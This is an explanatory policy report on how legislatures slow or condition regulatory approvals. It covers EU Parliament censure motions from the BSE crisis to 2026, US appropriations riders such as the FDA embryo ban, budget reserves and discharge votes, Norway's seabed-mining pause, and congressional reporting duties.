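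Parliament continued to receive reports on BSE twice a year. In April 1999 two members were pleased with the Commission's progress, but complained that 13 of the 15 member states had failed to carry out EU measures against the disease, according to CORDIS's *BSE crisis is not over*. The Commission had uncovered these failures itself by taking those countries to court. National governments were responsible for much of the work of keeping infected meat out of food, and Parliament had no power to dismiss them.

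### How much did the threat achieve?

Santer seems to have proposed the main reform partly to stop some members who were calling for the Commission's dismissal in January. He proposed it five weeks before the February votes, so he cannot have got the idea from the resolution. By the end of 1997, European Voice had reported that he and his colleagues took the threat seriously, whereas Parliament's earlier threats had "always fizzled out".

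MEPs claimed a victory after the February vote, but the Commission said privately that it had conceded little, according to The Irish Times' *MEPs pull back from censuring Commission on BSE after compromise*. Both sides had an interest in their version, because the Commission would have invited more threats by admitting it had given way, and MEPs wanted voters to see that their inquiry had achieved something.

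The disease also put pressure on the Commission. About twenty people had died, and consumers had stopped trusting beef. Even without a threat of dismissal, the Commission would have had good reason to show the public that farm officials no longer ran the scientific committees. Santer could also admit past mistakes with little damage to himself, since most were made before he took office.

The threat probably made more difference after February than before. By then Santer had announced the reorganisation, but he still had to appoint scientists, find inspectors and get the departments to cooperate, and reforms often stall at this stage. The deadline gave him a reason to finish within the year, and the follow-up committee could check whether he had. Without a similar crisis in which Parliament made no threat, nobody can say how much of the work the Commission would have done anyway.

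Some officials doubted that the reorganisation would matter. One national official told European Voice in January that the change would look better, but that the consumer department would work under the same laws and pressures as the agriculture department. The new scientists soon gave some evidence that the reorganisation did matter, because they were willing to cause the Commission trouble with an important trading partner. In September their steering committee made recommendations on tallow and other cattle products that could have shut some American medicines out of the European market, and an American diplomat complained of "six giant steps backwards".

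### Approvals continued as before

The 1997 threat led the Commission to reform how it assessed risk, but did not make individual approvals depend on completed assessments. Even if the Commission had moved every scientific committee to Bonino's department, it could still have authorised a product while its scientists were waiting for data, unless the law on that kind of product prohibited this.

In the February debate, Happart complained that the Commission had just authorised imports of genetically modified maize, and the sale of medicines, without proof that they were harmless. The Commission had consulted three of its scientific committees before approving the maize, so he was partly disputing their judgement on that product. Parliament criticised the maize approval in a separate resolution in April, but the approval stayed in force, and Spanish farmers began growing the maize in 1998.

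The handling of British beef was closer to what a cautious legislator would want. The embargo stayed in place while scientists studied Britain's plan to export meat from herds certified free of BSE. But this resulted from an agreement at Florence in June 1996, eight months before Parliament's resolution, in which the EU's leaders said that scientists must examine each step towards lifting the ban. The agreement applied only to British beef.

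The more lasting result was the European Food Safety Authority, which the EU's food law set up in 2002 and which took scientific assessment out of the Commission altogether. The 1997 reorganisation was a step towards this, though a 1999 scandal over dioxins in Belgian food also pushed the governments to act. Officials could still depart from the scientists' opinion. Rules that forbid a decision until an opinion exists come from legislation on particular classes of product, such as genetically modified food.

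Parliament could have used a conditional censure to demand such rules. For example, it might have told the Commission to propose, by November, a law preventing any food authorisation from taking effect until the scientific committee had published its opinion. The Commission would probably have called this another attack on its right of initiative, and the Council would still have had to agree to the law. But the rule would still have applied after the crisis ended and members lost interest.

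### The overdue rules on endocrine disruptors

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that interfere with hormones. In a 2012 law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, Parliament and the Council banned most of them and told the Commission to set scientific criteria for identifying them by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, so regulators went on approving biocides using a stopgap test, which mainly caught substances already suspected of causing both cancer and reproductive harm.

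Sweden sued, with Parliament's support, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission had argued that it first had to study how different criteria would affect industry and others. The court replied that the law required no such study and that, in any case, a study could not excuse a missed deadline. But the law set no penalty for being late, and the judgment did not set a new deadline.

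In May 2016 Piernicola Pedicini, an Italian member of a Eurosceptic group, submitted a motion of censure. Del Monte's list of motions shows that 82 members signed it but that it lapsed without a vote for lack of signatures. A motion needed signatures from 76 of Parliament's then 751 members, so some of the 82 had presumably withdrawn theirs.

Pedicini had a stronger legal case than Happart, because a court had already found that the Commission was breaking the law, but he had much less support. His signatories came from Eurosceptic, far-left and far-right groups and from members without a group, while the leaders of the two largest groups had supported the 1997 deadline. Hormone disruption was also harder to explain to voters than a disease that had killed people who ate beef.

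The Commission published draft criteria in June 2016. It had already promised to publish them by that summer, so the motion probably made no difference. Parliament had more success with an ordinary veto. An older procedure allowed it to block the draft criteria for pesticides by a majority of its members. It did so in October 2017, by 389 votes to 235, because the draft exempted some chemicals designed to disrupt the hormones of pests. The Commission dropped the exemption, and the pesticide criteria took effect in late 2018, almost five years after the original deadline.

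### The resignation of 1999

The Santer Commission eventually fell, but for reasons unrelated to food safety. In late 1998 Parliament refused to approve the Commission's accounts for 1996, and members accused it of fraud, mismanagement and favouritism. A motion of censure failed in January 1999 by 293 votes to 232. The 232 votes in favour were nearly double the number cast for dismissal over BSE, and represented 42 per cent of those voting, according to The Irish Times' *Allegations against Commission to be investigated by `wise men'*.

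Parliament then put the Commission on probation, much as it had in 1997. A committee of independent experts had five weeks to examine a fixed list of allegations and report by 15 March. The committee concluded that the Commission had lost control of its administration, and wrote that it was becoming difficult to find anyone there with "even the slightest sense of responsibility". The commissioners expected Parliament to dismiss them and resigned together before it could vote.

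The experts' report helped the members who wanted to dismiss the Commission. In January their colleagues could say that the allegations were unproven, but by March a committee that the Commission had agreed to was publicly criticising it. A legislature that threatens to dismiss an executive over a premature approval would also benefit from having an outside body first establish that the assessment was incomplete.

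The whole Commission resigned because its president, Santer, could not remove individual members. He had failed to persuade Édith Cresson and Manuel Marín, the two commissioners at the centre of the allegations, to resign on their own. The new Commission did not take office until September and included four of the old commissioners.

In July 1999, four months after resigning, the old Commission fined British Airways over its payments to travel agents. The airline argued in court that a Commission that had resigned could not take such a decision. The judges rejected this argument because the commissioners had resigned voluntarily and Parliament had never adopted a motion of censure. The treaties now restrict the Commission to current business whether it resigns as a body or is censured, but product approvals still need decisions during that time.

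### The motions of 2025 and 2026

The European Parliament did not vote on any motion of censure between 2014 and July 2025. It then voted on four in just over six months, and Ursula von der Leyen's Commission survived all of them. The first concerned her text messages with the head of Pfizer during negotiations over Covid vaccines. It failed by 360 votes to 175, according to Parliament's *MEPs reject motion of censure against the European Commission*.

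In October 2025 the right-wing Patriots for Europe and the Left group each filed a motion of censure against the Commission, both citing the EU's trade deal with the United States, DW reported. The European Parliament's *MEPs reject motions of censure against the European Commission* reports that the motions failed by 179 votes to 378 and 133 to 383. The Patriots filed another motion in January 2026 over a trade agreement with South American countries, and it won 165 votes, according to Europe.Table's *European Parliament* (2026).

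| Motion | Main complaint | Votes for | Votes needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1997 | Handling of BSE | 118 | 314 |
| January 1999 | Mismanagement and fraud | 232 | 350 |
| May 2016 | Late criteria for endocrine disruptors | No vote | – |
| July 2025 | Messages about vaccine contracts | 175 | 361 |
| October 2025 (Patriots) | Trade deal with the United States, among others | 179 | 372 |
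| October 2025 (Left) | Trade deal with the United States, among others | 133 | 361 |
| January 2026 | Trade agreement with South American countries | 165 | 361 |

The last column calculates the two-thirds threshold from only the votes for and against, which gives the lowest possible figure. Of the motions that reached a vote, only the one in January 1999 won comfortably more than half the votes it needed.

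A motion to dismiss the Commission can be useful even to members who don't want it to pass, and even when it has no chance of passing. In July 2025 the Socialists used one to demand that the next EU budget keep the European Social Fund, which pays for training and jobs (Euronews, 2025). They could press von der Leyen because she wanted a convincing victory. A group worried about hasty approvals could bargain in the same way, perhaps for a promise to publish every assessment before the decision, but it would have to hope that the Commission kept its word after the vote.

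A two-thirds majority is harder to reach because the Commission's critics want different things. The Greens still backed von der Leyen in the same vote, although the Commission had dismantled much of the environmental programme it had promised them. Members who think the Commission approves pesticides too quickly would need the votes of others who think it regulates farmers too much. Even if no member had voted for both of the October 2025 motions, the two would have had 312 supporters in total, 49 short of a majority of Parliament.

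## Can a legislature use money to hold back approvals?

A regulator needs money to review applications, so a legislature can sometimes stop an approval by controlling the budget. Since December 2015 the US Congress has kept the FDA from considering trials that would make heritable changes to human embryos. In Norway, small parties have used their votes on the state budget to stop the government from licensing seabed mining until 2029. But withholding money is a poor way to make a regulator finish its assessments before it approves something, because the regulator also needs money to do the assessments.

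Legislatures have four main ways of doing this:

| Device | What the legislature does | Who must agree | Legal effect on approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations rider | Adds a clause to a spending law that forbids or conditions a particular use of the money | US: both chambers and the president | Can stop work on an approval until the clause expires |
| Budget reserve | Votes the money but withholds it until the regulator meets a condition | EU: Parliament and Council | None directly |
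| Refusal of discharge | Declines to approve how an EU body spent a past year's budget | European Parliament alone, after a recommendation from the Council | None |
| Budget bargaining | A party votes for the whole budget only if the government holds back approvals | The government and the parties whose votes it needs | None, unless the government changes the law |

### The American rider on human embryos

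The embryo rider was enacted on 18 December 2015 in the spending law for 2016, according to Cohen and Adashi (2016) in *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*. It covers research in which scientists intentionally create or modify a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. The rider bars the FDA from using its money to "notify a sponsor or otherwise acknowledge receipt of a submission" for such a trial, in the wording of a later House bill quoted by ERLC (2023), the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention.

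The rider has to address whether the FDA has received a submission because the agency's silence counts as permission to start a clinical trial. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to review plans involving embryos, the 30-day waiting period might have run out with nobody allowed to object. Under the rider, any such submission is therefore "deemed to have not been received," and permission to run the trial cannot take effect.

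The rider normally expires with the spending law that contains it, usually after one fiscal year, so Congress must keep renewing it. The first version was due to expire at the end of September 2016. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of its bill, as Biopolitical Times reported in *What Rider?*. Two weeks later, on 4 June, the full Appropriations Committee restored it by voice vote, according to Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*. A Chinese scientist had announced the first gene-edited babies in November 2018. Robert Aderholt, the Alabama Republican who introduced the rider, told the committee that editing embryos still had "too many unknowns", Scientific American reported.

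*Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House included the rider again in its fiscal 2027 bill, passed on 4 June 2026. Congress has not finished that bill. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, and such laws normally carry forward the previous year's restrictions. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026) reports that the White House budget office is preparing for another stopgap, lasting until 31 March. That would give the incoming Democratic majorities a chance to revisit the riders.

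Annual renewal gives legislators a regular occasion to ask whether a ban still makes sense. But the ban is part of a bill that also pays for farm programmes and food inspection, so the debate on it can be very short. Some riders last for decades. *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions* (Copeland, 2008) reports that Congress has stopped the White House budget office from reviewing certain agricultural marketing rules since 1983, and was still renewing that ban 25 years later.

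The embryo rider blocks the FDA's review as well as its approval. The FDA takes the rider to cover mitochondrial donation, and in 2017 it told John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, that it could not accept an application for a trial. Without an application, the agency cannot conduct a formal review and identify missing evidence. Britain's fertility regulator, by contrast, licensed the technique after four expert reviews of the science. Supporters of the rider who object to heritable changes on principle may not mind losing the review, but a legislature concerned about safety should forbid spending on the approval and continue to fund the review.

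### How often Congress uses riders

Congress uses riders much more often than it votes to overturn regulations under the Congressional Review Act. Copeland reports that agencies sent Congress nearly 48,000 final rules between April 1996 and April 2008, and that Congress used the Act to overturn only one. In *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (2010), the political scientist Jason MacDonald found that Congress used hundreds of riders a year. He argued that they bring agencies' decisions closer to what a majority in Congress wants than ordinary legislation would. A president can veto a rider only by vetoing the whole spending bill, which may shut down part of the government.

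MacDonald's count includes many kinds of riders, but only some concern regulation, and even fewer concern product approvals. The count therefore shows that Congress can pass riders easily, but it does not measure how often they have held back a premature approval.

Congress's rules make it harder to write a rider that requires an assessment before an approval. Saturno (2023), in *Limitations in Appropriations Measures*, explains that a spending bill may limit the use of money but generally may not change the law. The limit must be worded negatively, as a ban on spending. During debate on a fiscal 1910 fortifications bill, the chair of the House rejected an amendment requiring that all materials be American-made, but allowed it after its sponsor reworded it to forbid spending on anything except American goods.

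A limit also may not give an agency new duties or make its money depend on a future event. A clause withholding money "until the assessment is complete" could break both rules. The rules take effect only if a member of Congress objects, and the House usually waives most objections to what is already in the bill. If Congress passes the clause anyway, it has full legal force. Copeland found conditional restrictions of this kind in the spending law for 2008.

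A cautious drafter could refer to an existing duty: "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to issue an approval if the agency has not published the assessment required by section 5." This wording would probably survive an objection, because it would require nothing of the agency beyond what section 5 already requires. It also would not restrict the money for assessments.

Appropriators often put their wishes in the committee report that accompanies a spending bill. The report has no legal force, but agencies generally comply, partly because the committee can cut their money the following year. Newberger and colleagues counted 143 instructions to the FDA in the House report for 2027. Legislators can use this influence to press for speed as well as caution. In the same report, the committee encourages the FDA to use AI to streamline approvals and give Americans faster access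 to safe products.

### Riders that delay protection

Business groups have also persuaded Congress to use riders against safety rules. In the 1990s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration wanted employers to prevent injuries from heavy lifting and repetitive movements. Between 1995 and 1998, Congress repeatedly barred it from issuing an ergonomics standard. When the last of these bans ended in 1998, Congress paid for a scientific review of the subject. In August 1999 the House voted 217 to 209 to block the standard until the review was finished, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

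The agency issued its standard in November 2000, two months before the review came out. The reviewers found that physical strain at work contributed to these injuries and that employers could reduce the risk. Congress cancelled the standard anyway in March 2001, the only time in Copeland's count that it overturned a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Some members had other objections that the review could not settle, particularly the cost to employers.

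Congress imposed a clearer study requirement on mining. In 1998 it delayed stricter rules for mines on federal land while the National Research Council studied the existing ones. The following year it allowed the Interior Department to issue new rules only if they were consistent with the council's recommendations. Waiting for the study kept the weaker rules in place longer. Although delaying an approval keeps a product off the market, delaying a restriction lets the risky activity continue, so a legislature that wants more caution has to consider what people may do during the wait.

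### Money held in reserve

A budget reserve is gentler than a rider, because the regulator keeps most of its money and can get the rest by meeting conditions. In October 2021, the European Parliament asked to put €90 million, about 12 percent of the proposed 2022 budget of Frontex, the EU's border agency, into a reserve. It wanted to freeze the money until Frontex hired three deputy directors and 20 human rights monitors it lacked, and set up a better system for reporting serious incidents at the borders (Saurel, 2022, *Frontex under the budgetary scrutiny of the European Parliament*).

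Members of the European Parliament supported freezing €90 million of Frontex's budget by 470 votes to 96, with 125 abstentions, but Parliament shares power over the budget with the Council. The governments in the Council did not want the extra work of releasing the money later. They also sit on Frontex's management board and had little reason to give Parliament more influence over the agency. Parliament's negotiators had other priorities, so they gave way. The final budget cut €65 million from the agency's proposed budget instead of holding money in reserve. Parliament's fact sheet *Budgetary control* states that Parliament withheld the €90 million, but Saurel's account of the negotiations shows that the proposal failed.

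The cut was a worse way to get the monitors hired than the reserve, because Frontex would not get the €65 million back by hiring them. Frontex does not approve products, but an approval regulator would respond to the same incentives. Its legislature would have to choose carefully which money to freeze. If the regulator needs more toxicologists to finish its assessments, freezing their salaries will make it slower. The legislature could instead freeze the money for a new headquarters or a publicity campaign.

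### Refusing to approve the accounts

The European Parliament has more freedom when it reviews past spending. Each year it decides whether to grant discharge, which means approving how the Commission and other EU bodies carried out their budgets two years earlier. The Council only makes a recommendation. Parliament normally decides by mid-May but may postpone the decision for about six months and list what it wants changed.

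In May 2012 the European Parliament postponed discharge for the two agencies whose scientists assess food and medicines for the Commission. The vote on the European Food Safety Authority was 321 to 306, with 14 abstentions, according to Parliament's *2010 discharge* summary for that agency. Members were worried about links with industry. The chair of the authority's management board had sat on the board of the International Life Sciences Institute, which food, chemical and pharmaceutical companies finance. The head of the unit on genetically modified organisms had left for a biotechnology company, and the authority had not properly examined the possible conflict of interest.

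Parliament told the authority to treat its board members' and experts' recent work for the institute as a conflict of interest. It also asked for a written report by 30 June on how the authority was carrying out its new independence policy. Parliament called the average cost of the 15-member board's meetings, €92,630 each, unacceptable.

The European Parliament's *2010 discharge* (2012) records that the European Medicines Agency lost its discharge vote by 340 to 268. The agency's former director had joined a consultancy for drug companies almost immediately after leaving. Parliament wanted the agency to check every expert's declaration of interests and report the results by the end of August. It also decided to wait for the EU Court of Auditors' special report on conflicts of interest.

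The agencies made changes over the summer. The food authority's new rules on independence came into force in July, and experts who broke them could be excluded for five years, according to the European Parliament's *2010 discharge* decision on the authority. The European Parliament's *2010 discharge* decision on the medicines agency reports that the agency compared its active experts' declarations with their CVs. In September the budgetary control committee voted by a large majority to clear both agencies, according to Agence Europe's *European Environment Agency's spending criticised* (2012), and Parliament granted discharge in October.

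The postponement probably hurried these changes, though the food authority had begun work on its independence policy before the vote. Both agencies kept working through the summer, and the postponement delayed no scientific opinions or product approvals. As in 1997, Parliament had pressed for more trustworthy assessors without making approvals wait for their assessments.

Discharge works mainly by embarrassing the people in charge. The director of the EU's asylum agency resigned in June 2018, two months after Parliament postponed its discharge, but the EU's anti-fraud office was also investigating him. Parliament's refusal in 1998 to approve the Commission's accounts contributed to the Commission's resignation the following year. The Council, which represents national governments that do not depend on Parliament to stay in office, has mostly ignored this pressure. Parliament has refused it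 discharge every year since 2009 for failing to cooperate, and postponed the decision again in April 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget signed off, but rule of law lapses alarm MEPs*.

### Norway's pause on seabed mining

In January 2024 Norway's parliament voted 80 to 20 to open about 280,000 square kilometres of seabed between Norway and Greenland to exploration for copper, cobalt and other metals. Norway's environment agency had warned that the government's impact assessment did not provide enough knowledge about marine life to justify the decision. Parliament required that the first plans to extract minerals be submitted to it for approval. The government planned to award the first exploration licences in 2025.

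Norway's government was a minority coalition of Labour and the Centre Party, which together held 76 of the 169 seats. To pass its budget, it relied on the Socialist Left Party, which had 13 seats and opposed seabed mining. On 1 December 2024 the Socialist Left agreed to support the 2025 budget, and in return the government cancelled the planned licensing round. The deal stopped licensing for a year, even though parliament had supported seabed mining by four to one. The Conservatives and the Progress Party still favoured mining, but they were in opposition and would not vote for Labour's budget to save the licensing round.

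The first deal covered only 2025, and ministers called it a postponement. After the September 2025 election, Labour governed alone and needed the votes of four smaller parties. Their budget deal that December ruled out licences until the end of the parliamentary term in 2029. It also cut public funding for mapping seabed minerals.

The cut may leave parliament with much the same evidence gap in 2029. A party that opposes mining has little reason to pay for mineral mapping, which mainly helps mining companies find deposits, but the research ships that do it can also film the seabed and take samples that biologists use. Before the pause, the government had argued that companies with exploration licences would collect much of the missing environmental data. If neither the companies nor the state does the work, the next parliament will not know much more about which species live near the deposits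 or how they would respond to clouds of sediment.

Opponents of mining reply that exploration creates companies and jobs that depend on extraction, which makes extraction harder to refuse later. They also point out that the state can study deep-sea life without licensing anyone to look for metals. This second argument is good if the state pays for the studies. The parties could have moved the mapping money to ecological surveys, published the results and made the end of the pause depend on them. Instead, the pause ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has answered the environment agency's objections.

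The pause is also easier to reverse than a statutory moratorium. Parliament did not undo its decision to open the seabed, so a new majority could restart the licensing round without changing the law. Until then, the smaller parties can use the yearly budget to enforce the deal, because Labour would soon need their votes again if it broke its promise.

### Regulators that live on fees

Cutting a regulator's appropriation has less effect if applicants' fees pay for much of its work. Representative Andy Harris said in *Harris Floor Remarks on H.R. 8646* that the House bill for 2027 would give the FDA $3.36 billion in appropriations, out of a total budget of $7.1 billion including fees. Fees would supply about 53 percent of its money, so a 10 percent cut in the appropriation would reduce the total by less than 5 percent. The European Medicines Agency got 73 percent of its revenue from fees in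 2010 and 14 percent from the EU budget.

A rider can still restrict how the FDA spends its drug fees, because the agency may spend them only as far as a spending law allows. Congress has also barred the FDA from collecting the fees if congressional funding for the agency falls below a set floor. Regulators that may spend their fees without a yearly vote are harder to control in this way.

The EPA's power to charge fees for chemical reviews has become a small bargaining chip. According to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), the stopgap law of September 2026 extended this power only to 11 December, after Congress postponed changes to the chemicals law. If the power lapsed, firms would still need the agency's decision before making a new chemical, but the agency would have less money for reviews, so the queue would grow.

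The result would be worse if approval were the default. Suppose again that firms file 100 applications a year and the regulator can fully review 60. The legislature, annoyed by hasty approvals, cuts the staff by a quarter, so the regulator can review only 45. The number of products reaching the market unreviewed then rises from 40 to 55. If one in ten of them is dangerous, the cut adds one or two dangerous products a year. If refusal were the default, the 55 unreviewed applications would wait instead.

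A firm deadline for every decision would also make it dangerous to punish the regulator with the cut, because the regulator would have 45 percent of a full review's time for each application instead of 60 percent. On the same assumptions as before, the error in each assessment would be about 49 percent larger than in a full review, up from 29 percent.

### The duty to keep working while money lasts

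Congress may try to stop a review by providing no new money for it, but this does not cancel the regulator's legal duties. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider an application for a permanent waste repository and decide on it within about three years. The Energy Department applied in 2008 to build one at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration then abandoned the project, and the commission shut down its review in 2011, although it still had at least $11.1 million that Congress had appropriated for it.

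States with nuclear waste, including South Carolina and Washington, asked a court to make the commission continue its review. The commission replied that it had too little money to finish and that Congress had recently provided no more. In *In re Aiken County* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the commission by two votes to one. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a president or agency may not ignore a legal duty because of a policy disagreement. The commission had to continue the review until its money ran out or Congress changed the law.

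Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought it pointless to order the commission to spend its last $11 million on a review it could not complete. The money was still useful, as it let the commission's staff publish the remaining volumes of their safety report by January 2015. The staff found that the design met most of the requirements, but that the Energy Department did not control the necessary land and water rights. The commission has never decided whether to license the repository, and California's nuclear moratorium remains in force because the repository does not exist.

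Under the ruling, if the law requires a regulator to decide every application, a small budget does not excuse it from deciding while it still has money. A legislature that cuts the budget to slow approvals may therefore find that the regulator keeps approving applications with whatever staff remain. Courts are reluctant to infer from the size of a budget that Congress meant to suspend a duty, so Congress has to stop the approvals in the text of a law, as it did with the embryo rider.

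### When the president will not spend the money

A president might also refuse to spend money that Congress has provided for more assessors. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who asks Congress to cancel spending can withhold the money for 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money.

In August 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid with fewer than 45 days left in the fiscal year, so the money could expire before he had to release it. This tactic is known as a pocket rescission, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) considers it illegal. But in September the Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep about $4 billion frozen during a lawsuit, because it thought the Impoundment Control Act probably prevented the aid groups from suing. GAO also found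 in 2025 that the administration had unlawfully withheld money for medical research and other programmes.

In *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), Akin expects the incoming Democratic leaders of the appropriations committees to demand limits on pocket rescissions. Congress has already used a rider in a related dispute over grants. The September stopgap bars the White House budget office from implementing its proposed changes to federal financial assistance rules before 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

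Congress would find it easier to forbid an approval through a spending ban than to make the executive pay for a better assessment, because the president cannot defeat a ban by withholding money. A president who wants quick approvals could leave new posts for toxicologists empty, even if Congress had funded them. The administration has already cut the FDA's workforce significantly, Newberger and colleagues report, and the House committee has expressed concern about whether the agency has enough staff.

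The president's officials could still disobey the ban. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) explains that the Antideficiency Act prohibits them from spending money in breach of a rider. Deliberate violations are a crime, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to bring the case, and it has apparently never prosecuted anyone under the Act. Presidents have also claimed that some riders exceed Congress's powers and do not bind them. This argument would be weaker against a ban on approving a drug or a reactor than against a rider that interferes with diplomacy or military command, because regulators get their power to approve drugs and reactors from Congress.

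## What do reporting duties and inquiries achieve?

Legislators cannot object to a hasty approval unless they know about it, so they require agencies to report and they hold inquiries. The US Congress has demanded thousands of reports from federal agencies but has no reliable record of how many arrive. Hearings seem to make problems somewhat less likely to recur. In the largest study of them, problems that got a hearing recurred 33 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for similar problems that didn't.

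### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways of overseeing an agency. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for complaints and make complaining easier, for example by giving citizens and interest groups access to an agency's records and the right to challenge its decisions in court.

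Members of Congress have good reasons to prefer fire alarms (responding to complaints) to police patrols (routinely checking agencies' decisions). Much of a patrol's time goes to decisions that bother nobody, while a complaint often comes from a voter who will be grateful for help. With fire alarms, interest groups also do most of the monitoring at their own expense. According to Magazinnik's (2020) lecture notes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, McCubbins and Schwartz therefore concluded that agencies were highly accountable to Congress.

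How much legislators learn from complaints depends on the rules for making them, a question that *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines. If complaining is free and easy, so many disappointed applicants will do it that legislators will struggle to pick out the serious cases. If it requires a lawsuit, legislators will hear mostly from people who can afford lawyers. A complaint may also achieve nothing until a legislator decides to intervene, and Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars knew much less about those decisions than about the rules.

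### Dangers the victims cannot see

Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators rely on complaints from those affected, works badly if people cannot tell what harmed them. Doctors noticed thalidomide because it caused rare and striking birth defects. Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, was harder to link to harm because it raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial confirmed the danger. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, estimated that it had caused tens of thousands of extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

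Suppose a product raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. Among 1,000 users, about 15 will have a heart attack instead of 10, and none of the 15 can know whether the product was responsible. Researchers would need to compare two groups of about 7,700 people each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

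Applicants know what each month of delay costs them, so a legislature that relies on complaints will hear a lot about slow reviews and very little about missing assessments. The few people who might notice a missing assessment before anyone is hurt include the regulator's own scientists, outside researchers with access to the data, and competitors who had to do the full set of tests. Legislators can make it safer for these people to speak up, but to find hidden dangers they also need routine checks of their own, or patrols. A patrol can be inexpensive if it only checks whether each approval has an assessment and whether the assessment came before the approval.

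Oversight by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees the FDA, fell substantially from the late 1980s, as members paid less attention to what officials were doing and more to policy in general. *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald 2023) found this decline using hearing transcripts from 1969 to 2018. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) used a broader definition of oversight and found that Congress does it much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Both findings could be right if committees now ask many of their questions outside hearings.

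### Five duties and how to evade them

A legislature can choose among several kinds of report, and an agency can comply with any of them without telling anyone much.

| Duty | What it can reveal | How an agency can comply and reveal little |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic statistics | Whether approvals are outrunning assessments | Stop the clock on late files, or loosen the definition of "complete" |
| A notice for each approval | Which product the agency approved, when and on what evidence | Send hundreds of nearly identical notices |
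| A written reason for overruling experts | A disagreement that officials might have kept private | Give a stock reason, or avoid asking the experts |
| Direct reports from scientific staff | Doubts that managers would have edited out | Appoint agreeable scientists, or give them no time to write |
| Audit by a body that answers to the legislature | Whether the files match the agency's claims | Delay documents and comments until the findings are old |

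Statistics on review times can be misleading if an agency leaves out pauses. The EPA suspended the clock on chemical reviews, so by its own count hardly any were late. A law that requires such statistics should therefore require the agency to count calendar days from filing, including any pauses.

Individual notices are useful if there are few of them, so a regulator could send one only when it approves something with a required item missing.

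Since 2007, American law has required the FDA to publish a summary of its reasons within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The summary must note any disagreements within the review team and how officials resolved them. The requirement mattered for Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, the FDA's outside advisers considered whether the main trial showed that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA approved it in June 2021 and published memos explaining why, so doctors and legislators could read the arguments for and against approval.

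Two House committees investigated the FDA's approval of Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. In December 2022 their staff criticised the agency for working unusually closely with Biogen and failing to record some of its contacts with the company. By then the drug had been approved for 18 months, and it stayed approved. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, probably limited the drug's use more than the inquiry did, by refusing to pay for it outside clinical studies. An agency can also avoid this kind of embarrassment by not consulting advisers, and the FDA consulted them less often once it had review deadlines.

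Direct reports from staff are rarer. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the American tax agency, reports to Congress twice a year, and the law forbids her superiors to review the text first. A legislature could give the chief scientist of an approval regulator the same right. Without it, a worried scientist may have to wait for an invitation to testify. Graham was invited to testify in November 2004, after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx, and told a Senate committee that the FDA could not protect the country from another such drug. His managers disagreed, but in 2007 Congress gave the agency more power to order safety studies and label changes.

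An auditor can look at files that a committee has no time to read. But GAO normally lets an agency comment on a draft before publication, and a slow agency can delay the report. GAO (2025) found that the Defense Department's average time to comment had grown by about 23 percent in two years, which made some reports to Congress late. Audits can also identify a problem without solving it. In 2025 GAO was still repeating its 2023 finding about the EPA's late chemical reviews.

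### Thousands of reports and no complete list

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) identified more than 3,000 reporting duties in laws passed in 2017 and 2018, and its keyword search probably missed some. Reporting duties are easy to agree on. If members disagree about giving an agency a new power, they can grant it and require a report on how the agency uses it. The reports take up staff time, which matters to a regulator already short of assessors.

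Nobody knows how many reports federal agencies must send Congress. The Clerk of the House publishes a 476-page list each year. The list still includes most of about 500 reports that agencies no longer have to send, according to LLSDC's *Sources for Finding Mandated Reports to Congress by U.S. Federal Agencies*, a guide by Washington law librarians. It also omits some reports that agencies send.

A law enacted in December 2022 created a public online collection of the reports that agencies must send to Congress (Library of Congress, 2024). With limited exceptions, an agency must deposit each report between 30 and 60 days after sending it to Congress, according to GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports*. In July, *Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (2026) compared the 1,057 reports in the collection with the 3,297 reporting duties on the Clerk's list. It could match reports to only 266 of the duties,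 or about 8 percent, and 395 reports matched nothing on the list.

Agencies did not necessarily ignore 92 percent of their duties. They may have sent reports to committees without depositing them, the law does not cover every duty, and the matching was imperfect. The list is also hard to use. The software first missed six pages that contained all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's duties, because the text on them was rotated relative to the rest.

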